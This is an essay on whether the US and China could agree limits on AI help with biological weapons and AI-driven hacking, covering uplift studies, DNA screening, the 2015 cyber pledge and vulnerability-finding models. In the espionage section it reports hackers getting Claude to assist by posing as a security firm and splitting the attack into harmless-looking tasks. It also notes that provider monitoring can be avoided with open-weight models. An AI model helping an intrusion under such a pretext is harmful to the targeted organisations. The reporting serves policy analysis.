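China says it wants a verification mechanism and calls it the most effective way to build trust. It may be sincere, but it risks little by supporting one while Washington and Moscow are raising objections. China and the United States could not even agree on how to mention the Tianjin Guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct that Chinese and foreign scientists wrote in 2021. China wanted the report to endorse them and would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". The United States proposed deleting the sentence.

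The final week of talks opened on 7 December. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that AI and other tools were making biology's destructive power more accessible, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. A senior diplomat warned in August that four years of work may be lost if the group fails.

### The American proposal to verify with AI

Trump surprised specialists in September 2025 when he promised an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". But The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* reports that he spent less than two minutes on the proposal and that no policy paper followed. In December, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told diplomats that AI could help countries fill in their annual reports, notice worrying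 research and screen DNA orders. He returned to verification only at the end and did not connect it to AI.

AI could still help check compliance by comparing a country's reports with its scientific papers and equipment purchases and pointing out what doesn't match. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that this could increase trust between members but could not create a verification system they had not agreed to. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warns that AI built for checking compliance could also help a country hide violations.

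False alarms are another obstacle. Suppose that 10 of the world's 10,000 relevant laboratories are doing forbidden work. A very good system might flag 90% of the guilty laboratories and only 1% of the innocent ones. That would be 9 guilty laboratories and about 100 innocent ones, and someone would have to visit them all to tell them apart. The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) accordingly proposes combining remote monitoring with proportionate on-site measures and allowing governments to appeal against a bad assessment. AI might reduce the number of visits, but it would not remove the secrecy problem that helped end the talks in 2001.

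### What carries over to AI

Inspections are much less important if the aim is to stop terrorists. The United States benefits when China stops a terrorist group from buying dangerous material, even without seeing inside a Chinese military laboratory, and China benefits in the same way from American policing. In 2004, only three years after the verification protocol failed, the United States, Russia and China joined a unanimous UN Security Council vote requiring every country to keep biological weapons from non-state actors.

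The same reasoning applies to AI. The Standard quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who wrote before the Beijing summit of May 2026 that a biological weapon that a non-state actor made with AI could be catastrophic for both countries. He also doubted that China would make and keep strong commitments on AI safety. His doubt matters less for measures each government would want at home anyway.

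Great powers also have little use for AI that helps beginners make biological weapons, because they already employ trained virologists. A rule that keeps such help from the public therefore takes almost nothing away from their armed forces.

AI for expert biologists is much harder to limit. Systems that might help a weapons designer also help companies find drugs, vaccines and better industrial microbes, and both countries want to lead in those industries. The chair of the convention's working group mentioned reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He described this as both a security problem and a medical opportunity. A ban on powerful biological AI would therefore have a large V, even if no government wanted the weapons.

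Governments will also want AI for biodefence, and may ask it questions that a public model should refuse. Each would want an exemption for its own laboratories, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the exempt work was defensive. An agreement could cover only public access and exempt those laboratories, but it would then do nothing about a state programme such as the one Washington accuses Russia of running.

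### How much AI helps beginners

Terrorists have struggled with biological weapons even without AI safeguards to stop them. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed. How much AI would help such groups depends on whether they lack information, which a model can supply, or practical skill, which it may not be able to supply.

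Tests on a computer suggest a large effect. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks difficult questions about laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. Anthropic had people write plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as plans written with only the internet. Neither test measured whether people could carry out the laboratory work, such as growing a virus.

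Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices do biology work in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. A random half could use the leading models of mid-2025 and the internet, while the other half had only the internet. Over eight weeks, everyone attempted five tasks that imitated the work of producing a virus, using harmless materials. Nobody taught them how, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

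AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew human cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| What experts and skilled forecasters had predicted for the central tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |

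The people with AI did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and those who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, however, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

The main result does not rule out a doubling of the odds of success, because so few people in either group finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting one. The trial is much better evidence against the very large effects that computer tests might suggest. Participants struggled to get accurate answers from the models and could not always recognise wrong ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

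Other features of the trial could make the danger look smaller than it is. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI and could not study at home, the models are now more than a year old, and trained biologists might have gained more than beginners. Others could make it look larger, because the laboratory was already equipped, nobody had to obtain dangerous material, the models' safety filters were off, and participants did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project.

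Even a modest effect could justify a rule if the harm were large enough. Suppose an attack that would do 10,000 units of damage to a country has a 0.5% chance of happening each year without AI. If AI made the attack 1.4 times as likely, the chance would rise to 0.7%, and removing the increase would be worth 20 units a year. Removing it would be worth 80 units a year if AI made the attack 2.6 times as likely, and nothing if AI gave no help. The true uncertainty is wider than this range because success at a laboratory task is a poor guide to the chance of an attack. Governments could reasonably agree on cheap measures now and still disagree about expensive ones.

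### The thresholds companies use

The leading American AI companies set their own limits on how much their models may help people make biological weapons, and these limits look broadly similar. OpenAI's rules have a "High" level for a model that could help a beginner create a known biological threat, and a "Critical" level for one that could help an expert create a dangerous new one. Anthropic also separates known weapons from new ones. The companies can sell a model that reaches the lower level, but only with stronger safeguards against misuse and theft.

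Companies sometimes apply the safeguards without proof that a model has reached the level. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out the danger, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent two months later. This caution is sensible, but it means a company's announcement that it has applied the safeguards isn't evidence that beginners can now make weapons.

In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower level. In November, it judged that the more powerful Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. One reason to share his doubt is that companies rely on safer substitute tests, because nobody can responsibly test a model by having experts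 use it to make a new weapon.

The companies also write the thresholds and judge whether they have crossed them. As with self-replication, they can loosen a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. A shared American and Chinese threshold would be harder to change, but officials would first have to agree on who counts as a beginner and how much help is too much.

### What an agreement could contain

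A narrow agreement could combine several measures, which differ in how well they meet the four tests. All of them do well on the test of shared harm, because a contagious disease could harm every country.

| Measure | Do states want what it restricts? | What would it cost? | Could rivals check it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before release | No, if each government controls its own tests | Some delay | Partly, by testing models after release |
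| Refusal safeguards | Little, outside biodefence | Refusals that frustrate honest scientists | Yes for public services, but not for military models |
| DNA synthesis screening | Little, if government laboratories can still order | A small cost per order and some privacy | Fairly well, through audits and test orders |
| Controls on hazardous data | Yes, for medicine and biodefence | Slower research | Poorly, because data is easy to copy |

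Under a testing rule, a developer or government would have to find out how much a model helps with making biological weapons before the public can use it. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, tests models that companies submit voluntarily. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the center to look for biological risks, among others. California passed a law that year that requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't require their models to reach a particular score.

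China has stricter approval rules but pays less attention to biological risks. Its 2023 rules require a security assessment before a company offers a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, but the official tests mostly concern content. Its non-binding 2025 safety framework lists the spread of weapons knowledge as a risk. Each government could therefore add a biological test to a process it already has. But if the test missed a danger, a rival might not find out until people were already using the model.

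Refusal safeguards would operate while people used the model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run a second program that monitors conversations and blocks hazardous answers. Rivals could test each other's public services from outside, as they could for self-replication. But a strict filter also blocks scientists who study the same diseases to cure them. Companies can reduce this problem by giving verified researchers wider access, although the two governments would probably not trust each other's lists of researchers. Refusal safeguards also work badly for open-weight models.

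### Screening orders for DNA

DNA synthesis screening applies when someone tries to turn information into a physical substance. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This helps even if the customer got advice from an AI model with no safeguards, or from no AI at all. It hinders armies and industry little, because legitimate laboratories can still get what they need.

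Many large suppliers already screen. GenScript, which has major operations in Nanjing, helped found an international industry group on screening in 2009. But a company that screens carefully bears the cost and may lose customers to one that doesn't, so suppliers have reason to want the same rule everywhere.

American policy has been unsettled. In 2024, the government told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025, Trump ordered officials to replace that policy within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The AI Action Plan called for a screening requirement with real enforcement. But rules tied to federal funding don't cover private buyers, and a terrorist would most likely pose as one of them.

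The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the country's laws covers illegal trade in pathogens, a ban on biological weapons and export controls on biological equipment. It mentions no requirement that suppliers screen DNA orders. The Tianjin Guidelines on responsible conduct for scientists are not binding. An agreement would therefore require both governments to adopt new rules, which at least avoids a dispute over which of them must change.

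Checking could be simple. Each government could audit its own suppliers, and an agreed neutral body could place harmless test orders that should trigger an alarm. A supplier would have to reveal whether it caught the order, but not its other customers or their research, so D would be small. The main gap would be machines that let laboratories make their own DNA, which would need separate controls.

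### Restricting hazardous data

Governments could also restrict the small part of biological data that would teach an AI model most about making diseases more dangerous. The developers of Evo, a model trained on genetic sequences, left out viruses that infect humans and animals for this reason. Later research suggested that further training could restore some of the missing ability, so leaving data out is at best a partial safeguard.

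Such limits are probably the hardest of the four measures to agree on. Vaccine makers need detailed data on dangerous viruses, sometimes within days of an outbreak. Developing countries already complain that export controls deny them useful technology, and they might see a joint American and Chinese limit as another way to keep them behind. Compliance would also be almost impossible to prove, because a government that promised to lock data away could keep a copy for its own use.

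### The danger in sharing test results

Sharing detailed results from biology tests could help people make biological weapons, though most proposals for cooperation assume that countries should tell each other what their tests find. A detailed test shows which problems would stop a beginner and which AI models can solve them, so a leaked report could help someone choose a model. The questions may be more sensitive than the scores. If experts from a government's biodefence programme wrote the questions, a rival could also learn from them which threats worry that government most.

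Researchers have found ways to limit what they share. Hong and colleagues used harmless materials, and an advisory board with biosecurity and national security experts reviewed the risks before allowing publication. In 2025, Microsoft researchers published a study of how AI could weaken DNA screening. They first warned suppliers, who improved their software, and then placed the sensitive data with an independent organisation that decides who may see it. This works because the suppliers and the researchers want the same thing. A Chinese or American agency would have to trust an organisation that might refuse its requests or grant those of its rival.

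Rival governments could begin by agreeing on test methods, including how to recruit participants, what to count as success and how large a trial must be. Each could then run the dangerous part separately at home. Both could also run the same set of harmless laboratory tasks to check whether their tests gave similar results. After that, each could tell the other only whether a model had crossed the agreed threshold and what safeguards it now had.

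Even this short message might reveal that a company was close to releasing a powerful model. If the model's weights were already public, the other government's weapons scientists would learn from the message which model to download. A warning about such a model would have to go quickly to the people who could limit the damage, such as DNA suppliers, with only the detail they needed to act.

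## Can states limit AI cyber offence while they are building it?

Governments gave up biological weapons partly because armies had little use for them, but governments have many uses for hacking. The United States, China and Russia all break into foreign computers and have begun to use AI in their cyber operations. A general ban would take away something they already rely on, so V, the advantage a state gives up, would be very large.

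Compliance would also be hard to check, which is why Vaynman and Volpe place cyber weapons in their "dead zone". But states do not value every target equally, and AI is finding flaws in software they all use. Some parts of the competition may therefore be easier to limit than the whole.

### Spying, sabotage and preparation for war

Spying is the most routine use of hacking, and governments now do some of it with commercial AI. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to try to hack about 30 companies and government agencies. The hackers told Claude they worked for a security firm and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and some of the passwords Claude reported finding didn't work.

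Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described a simpler case in July 2025. A malicious program sent requests to Alibaba's Qwen model, which wrote the commands for searching the victim's computer. CERT-UA linked the program, with moderate confidence, to a group that Western governments say belongs to Russian military intelligence. If that is right, Russian spies used a Chinese open-weight model on an American company's servers to attack Ukraine. An agreement between Washington and Beijing that covered only their own hackers would not have stopped them.

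American intelligence has used commercial models too. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 until June. The agency also protects American networks, so its staff may have used the model for defence, but Beijing is unlikely to assume that. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of using 42 hacking tools against the centre that keeps China's official time.

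Hackers also try to destroy things. In late December 2025, they attacked about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Operators lost contact with the farms, but the power and heating stayed on. Polish officials blamed groups linked to Russian intelligence.

Preparation for war is harder to notice because it causes no immediate damage. In 2024, American agencies said that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had hidden in the networks of energy, water and transport companies, in some cases for at least five years. These networks held little worth spying on, so the agencies concluded that the group wanted to be able to shut down services in a crisis. China denies involvement. *The Cyber Gap* (Ferren, Segal and Doshi) argues that China has built its hacking forces both for leverage in peacetime and for disruption in war. The organisers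 of an American exercise about Taiwan expect attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taipei without starting an open war, and they want Washington to prepare for them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*).

Washington is open about its plans. The White House (2026) promised in its March 2026 cyber strategy to use the "full suite" of defensive and offensive operations. It also praised the hacking done during the military operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, The Record reports. In September, officials previewed a Pentagon strategy that emphasised offensive operations and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*). US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, asked for $5 million for AI in fiscal 2026 and $138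 million in fiscal 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*).

Private companies will also be doing some of the hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) concludes that the March strategy suggests private companies will engage malicious hackers directly, and raises the question of how the government would vet the companies and approve their targets. In August, the White House authorised cyber firms to strike foreign targets, as Tucker (2026) reports in *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns*. A government that agreed to restrain its own hackers would have to restrain its contractors as well, and persuade its rival that it had done so.

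### Why restraint is so hard to prove

A government can show an inspector a missile and still use it later. But a cyber weapon often depends on a flaw that the target's engineers don't know about. If they see the weapon, they can fix the flaw and search their networks for traces of the weapon, which could reveal earlier break-ins. D, the damage from inspection, could therefore be as large as the value of the weapon.

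The NSA has already suffered this kind of exposure. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published secret hacking tools that it had apparently stolen from the agency. In March 2017, Microsoft fixed the most important flaw that the tools exploited, but many of its customers had not installed the fix by May, when a worm called WannaCry used one of the tools to exploit the flaw in about 150 countries. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. The worm harmed all three great powers or their allies. It locked British hospitals out of their records and hit Russia's interior ministry and Chinese universities.

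Inspectors would also struggle to show that a state had no AI cyber weapons. Officials could delete their tools before a visit and restore them from a copy afterwards. They could keep the same AI model for defence, and its files would not show whether they had also used it for attacks.

Even talks about AI can look like spying. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing. She wants Washington to keep talking to China about AI partly because the talks help the United States understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chinese officials can read the interview too, and may suspect American motives for talking.

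Without inspections, each side has to judge its rival by the attacks it discovers. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), a security company's study of Chinese hacking, explains that investigators almost never find one decisive piece of proof, so they combine clues such as the hackers' working hours, the language settings on their computers and the tools they reuse. Hackers can plant false clues, but they also make mistakes.

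AI could remove some of these clues, because an agent can work at any hour and write new tools for each attack. But a company that runs a commercial model can see what its customers ask for, which is how Anthropic discovered the campaign against the 30 organisations. Governments can avoid this monitoring by using open-weight models or building their own, and the most capable governments probably will.

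### The 2015 pledge on commercial theft

The United States and China once agreed to limit one kind of hacking. For years, Chinese hackers had stolen designs and trade secrets from American companies, especially in industries that Beijing wanted to develop. *A New Old Threat*, by Segal and Laskai, cites an independent commission that estimated American losses from all intellectual property theft at more than $300 billion a year and attributed 50% to 80% of the theft to China.

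President Barack Obama raised the subject with Xi in 2013, but Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying soon weakened his position. In May 2014, the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In the summer of 2015, news reports suggested that Washington was about to sanction Chinese state companies and officials. Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first state visit, so Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate.

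Obama and Xi announced the result on September 25, 2015. According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The pledge covered trade secrets and other confidential business information, but only if they were stolen "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has the same wording, so the two sides at least agreed on the text.

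Because the limit depended on intent, it did not cover ordinary spying. Either country could still steal a rival's military plans, and perhaps the designs of a company that made both weapons and civilian aircraft. FireEye gives the example of navigation technology, which a thief could want for military or commercial reasons. An investigator who saw only the break-in could not tell which reason the thief had.

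The two governments also promised to answer each other's requests for help investigating attacks. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how well this was working, and the governments would use a hotline to deal with disputes. These arrangements gave them a way to raise complaints, but neither could inspect the other's hacking units.

The United States gave up very little. When Obama announced the pledge, he said his government did not spy for commercial gain (White House, 2015). China had more to lose, and in return it avoided sanctions and a spoiled visit. The Carnegie Endowment nevertheless sees the pledge as the foundation of an international norm. China made similar promises to Britain, Canada and Australia, and the G20 group of large economies also condemned commercial theft by hacking.

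### Did the hacking stop?

Chinese hacking of American companies fell steeply. FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests, and recorded 60 break-ins by them in February 2013 but fewer than 10 in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reports that American security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its promise.

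But the pledge can't have caused most of the fall, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi's visit. After the pledge, 13 of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan. Segal denied that FireEye's figures proved the agreement worked (Segal, 2016, *Cyber Week in Review*).

American pressure fits the timing better, since the United States charged the five officers in May 2014. According to MIT Technology Review, some members of the Obama administration saw the decline as proof that their approach had worked. FireEye also points to Xi's reforms. He was bringing the military's scattered hacking units under central control, and his campaign against corruption discouraged officers from using government computers for private jobs.

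The hackers may also have become better at hiding. Segal and Laskai describe a shift from the military's rather noisy hackers to more skilled ones at the Ministry of State Security. FireEye, which mostly sees attacks on its own customers, might have missed their attacks. But Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official with access to much more evidence, said in 2018 that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since the agreement, Reuters reported. He was accusing China of breaking the pledge at the time, so he had no reason to flatter it. Some of the decline was therefore probably real, and the pledge may have prolonged it.

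The 2015 commitment did not last. In November 2017, the Justice Department charged three employees of a Chinese security firm with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, which makes satellite navigation equipment. A year later, it charged two more hackers with breaking into companies that store other businesses' data, with victims in at least a dozen countries. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said these two men had worked with the Ministry of State Security and that their activity violated the commitment. China called the accusations false, and no court has tried the two men.

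Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the breakdown. Beijing may have intended from the start only to avoid getting caught stealing. Or it may have decided the promise was no longer worth keeping once Donald Trump imposed tariffs and blocked Chinese investment.

Suppose that stealing secrets is worth 10 units a year to China and that sanctions would do it 15 units of harm. If China expects to be caught 90% of the time, the expected punishment is 13.5, which is enough to deter theft. If better hackers cut the chance of getting caught to 50%, the expected punishment falls to 7.5, less than the secrets are worth. Deterrence would also fail if Washington had already imposed 10 of the 15 units for other reasons. Only 5 units would be left to threaten, so the expected punishment would be 4.5 even with a 90% chance of detection.

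These explanations call for different remedies. Better detection would help if the hackers had learned to hide. If tariffs had left Washington with little more to threaten, it would have had to hold back some punishment it wanted to use in the trade dispute. An AI agreement could fail the same way if its only enforcement were the threat of export controls that Washington imposed anyway.

### The UN norms on critical infrastructure

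The same 2015 summit endorsed a UN report that set out 11 voluntary norms for states in cyberspace. Experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had agreed on the report that July. Under one norm, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, or stop it from serving the public. Other norms cover protecting emergency response teams and helping a country whose infrastructure is under attack.

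The wording leaves room for much of what states do. The norm on infrastructure applies only to activity that violates a state's obligations under international law, and governments disagree about what those obligations are. It also forbids damage rather than access, so a hacker who hides in a water company's network and waits for a war could claim to have complied with it.

States have broken even the clear part of the UN norms. In December 2015, the same month that the General Assembly endorsed them, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by an American estimate. Its victims included Rosneft,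 Russia's state oil company. Seven governments publicly blamed Russia, as Segal and Laskai recount, but the attack on Poland in 2025 suggests that this did not deter Russia for long.

American conduct raises questions too. After the operation against Maduro in January 2026, Trump said that the lights of Caracas had gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have". If hackers caused the blackout, they cut power to civilians as well as soldiers. Washington could reply that the norms apply only in peacetime and that the laws of war applied here. But Russia could say the same about Ukraine, so the norm is weakest when a state would most want to attack a power grid.

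Nobody can count the attacks that governments decided against, so how often they observe the norm is difficult to measure. Large power cuts caused by hackers are rare, but this may only be because they are hard to carry out or because governments fear retaliation. All UN members have reaffirmed the norms since, and in July 2025 they agreed to create a permanent forum to discuss them. They evidently find the norms useful for accusing others, which may have some value even when the norms do not restrain governments.

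### What Claude Mythos changed

Repairing software and attacking it both start with finding its flaws. In April 2026, AI became much better at this. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers had not known about. Every major operating system and web browser had some of them.

One flaw the model found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine. It found nearly all the flaws without human guidance. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that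 the model also turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks.

Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. Anthropic expected attackers to have a similar model before long, and wanted defenders to fix flaws first.

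No Chinese institution took part, even after the project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Anthropic presented the project as a priority for democratic states and said the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Its caution is understandable, because a Chinese bank that could search its own software for flaws could also search an American bank's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, calls Chinese access "politically radioactive" in Washington.

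China still benefits from some of the work. Its companies run Linux and can install the same fixes as everyone else. But nobody in the project is checking software that only Chinese institutions use, and Beijing cannot know whether the Americans have reported every flaw they found. It has reason to wonder, because the NSA has access to a later version of Mythos.

The American government then restricted access further. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks sensitive requests about hacking and biology. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable or Mythos. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as unprecedented and notes that it applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company switched off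 both models for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out that the US government had not published the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* asks whether a company exports anything when its model answers a question from abroad. If it does, the US government can decide which foreign hospitals and banks may use the best American tools to protect themselves.

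The Commerce Department ended the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander wrote two weeks later that Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American users. In October, Anthropic opened its most capable models to security professionals who pass its checks, with three levels of access.

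Keeping such a model scarce also delays defenders. DiMolfetta (2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*) reports that CISA, the US agency that protects civilian networks, got full access to Mythos Preview only in June, about two months after the launch. Military defenders want these tools as much as attackers do. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) describes a US Army plan for a network protection team made up entirely of AI agents. NATO staff built and used agents in a November exercise with OpenAI's help (Tucker, 2026, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*). A treaty that banned models with advanced hacking skills would take them away from these defenders too.

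### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, AI found flaws in software that both rivals depend on. About 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language that volunteers and companies maintain. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, security researchers checked its code with OpenAI and Google models and reported two critical flaws, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21.

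Word had leaked before the fixes were ready. Many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before websites could install the new version, since a published fix shows where the flaw was. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass attacks.

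Chinese and American websites ran the same code, so both were vulnerable, and neither country could have repaired its own sites without publishing the repair for the other. An earlier warning between governments might have given both more time to prepare, but it would also have given their spies several days to exploit the flaws. It would probably be safest to release a finished fix to everyone at once.

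AI may also give governments less reason to keep flaws secret. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a research institute, studied more than 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discover and publish about 5.7% of a given stockpile each year. At that rate, a spy agency with 100 flaws would still have about 84 after three years. If AI raised the rate to 50%, it would have 12 or 13.

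A government that keeps software flaws secret to exploit them would then leave its own country exposed for less and less benefit. But it could use AI to find replacements, and it might hurry to use each flaw before someone else fixed it. Faster discovery therefore makes repairing flaws more valuable, but it doesn't necessarily make governments less aggressive.

### Parts that rivals might set aside

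Negotiators could leave most hacking alone and try to protect a few things that both sides would rather keep working.

| Possible exemption | What a state would give up | How a breach would come to light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint repair of open-source software | Some secret flaws | Rarely, because a state can simply stay silent |
| Hospitals and banks | A way to cause chaos in a war, and some pressure in peacetime | Quickly, though finding the culprit could take months |
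| Nuclear command systems | A chance to disable a rival's weapons or see an attack coming | Only if the rival finds the intruder |
| Criminal ransomware | Little for Washington or Beijing, more for Moscow | Known suspects stay free after requests for their arrest |

Jointly repairing software flaws would require the least from governments. A 2021 case shows both the promise and the difficulty. An engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a dangerous flaw in Log4j, free software used in a huge number of business systems, and reported it to the volunteers who maintained the program, which helped protect companies everywhere. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with the company because it had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw. Chinese rules require companies to report flaws in their products to the ministry within 48 hours, and American officials have their own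 process for deciding which flaws to keep secret.

Rivals could avoid this conflict by letting researchers report flaws in open-source software directly to its maintainers and paying for the repairs. Neither side would have to reveal which flaws its spies had kept. If one side held some flaws back, the other would be no worse off than it is now, so C, the expected loss from undetected cheating, would be small.

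Someone could still use the cooperation as cover for sabotage. In 2024, an engineer noticed that a volunteer calling himself Jia Tan had planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a program in many versions of Linux, after about two years of helpful work. Nobody has publicly established whom he worked for. Independent reviewers would therefore have to check every repair, whichever country it came from.

A rule about hospitals would need to separate disruption from spying. Intelligence agencies may want a foreign leader's medical records, but they gain little by shutting down a cancer ward. The International Committee of the Red Cross has been developing a digital emblem that would identify a medical service's computers to human and AI attackers. Honest operators could programme their agents to leave those computers alone. Criminals could use the emblem to find victims, so hospitals would have to be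 able to remove it. Spies could also put it on their own computers to disguise them as medical ones.

Banks are harder to protect because states already hack financial targets. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a group that many experts link to Israel disrupted Iran's Bank Sepah and destroyed about $90 million in cryptocurrency. The American strategy of March 2026 presented the seizure of $15 billion in bitcoin from a Cambodian scam company as a success, according to The Record. The United States is unlikely to sign a rule that forbids such operations. It might accept a narrower ban on falsifying banks' records, because the American and Chinese economies are so closely connected that lost trust in one country's banks could spread to the other's.

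Nuclear command systems matter most, because a government that fears losing control of its weapons may feel pressure to use them early. In 2014 Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed that the United States, Russia and China agree to keep out of one another's nuclear command systems. Each would give up some warning of an attack and a possible way to stop one, which a military planner might consider too much to lose.

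The rule would also be hard to define. Some satellites and communication lines serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so an intruder looking for information about ships could end up in a nuclear network. A government could list the systems it wanted left alone, but its rival would then know where to look. The victim of a breach could not easily tell spying from sabotage, and might keep quiet to avoid admitting a weakness. The rule would therefore be an unverified promise, but it might still affect what commanders order and which networks they tell an AI agent to avoid.

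Ransomware gangs lock a victim's computers and demand payment. They resemble the terrorists in the biological case because a government can act against them without limiting its own forces. In January 2022, Russia arrested 14 suspected members of the REvil gang after an American request. The cooperation collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine weeks later. The Russian government may value such gangs because they hurt its rivals at no cost to the state and it can deny responsibility for their attacks.

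China has less reason to protect criminal gangs, and its 2015 promises included help with investigations. In October 2025, China and Russia were among more than 60 countries that signed a UN convention against cybercrime in Hanoi. The United States did not sign, and human rights groups warned that governments could use the convention to pursue critics. Washington could still ask Beijing for help with particular gangs and judge it by the results. This would not work with North Korea, whose government runs some of the thefts itself.

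### Is a partial deal worthless?

MacCarthy and Schonander want American and Chinese technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing dangers, with cyber threats among the first subjects. They think officials should not yet aim even for shared norms. Triolo is more ambitious and wants the two governments to define red lines around cyber operations that use AI. The record since 2015 mostly supports the cautious view. China went back to commercial theft, if the American charges are right, and Russia attacked power supplies after endorsing a norm against such attacks.

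A sceptic could add that states will exempt only the targets they didn't want to attack anyway, which is probably true of deliberate attacks. In a war over Taiwan, a government that expected to win by shutting down ports and power stations would do so even if it had promised not to. It would also spare hospitals without a promise if it had no use for attacking them.

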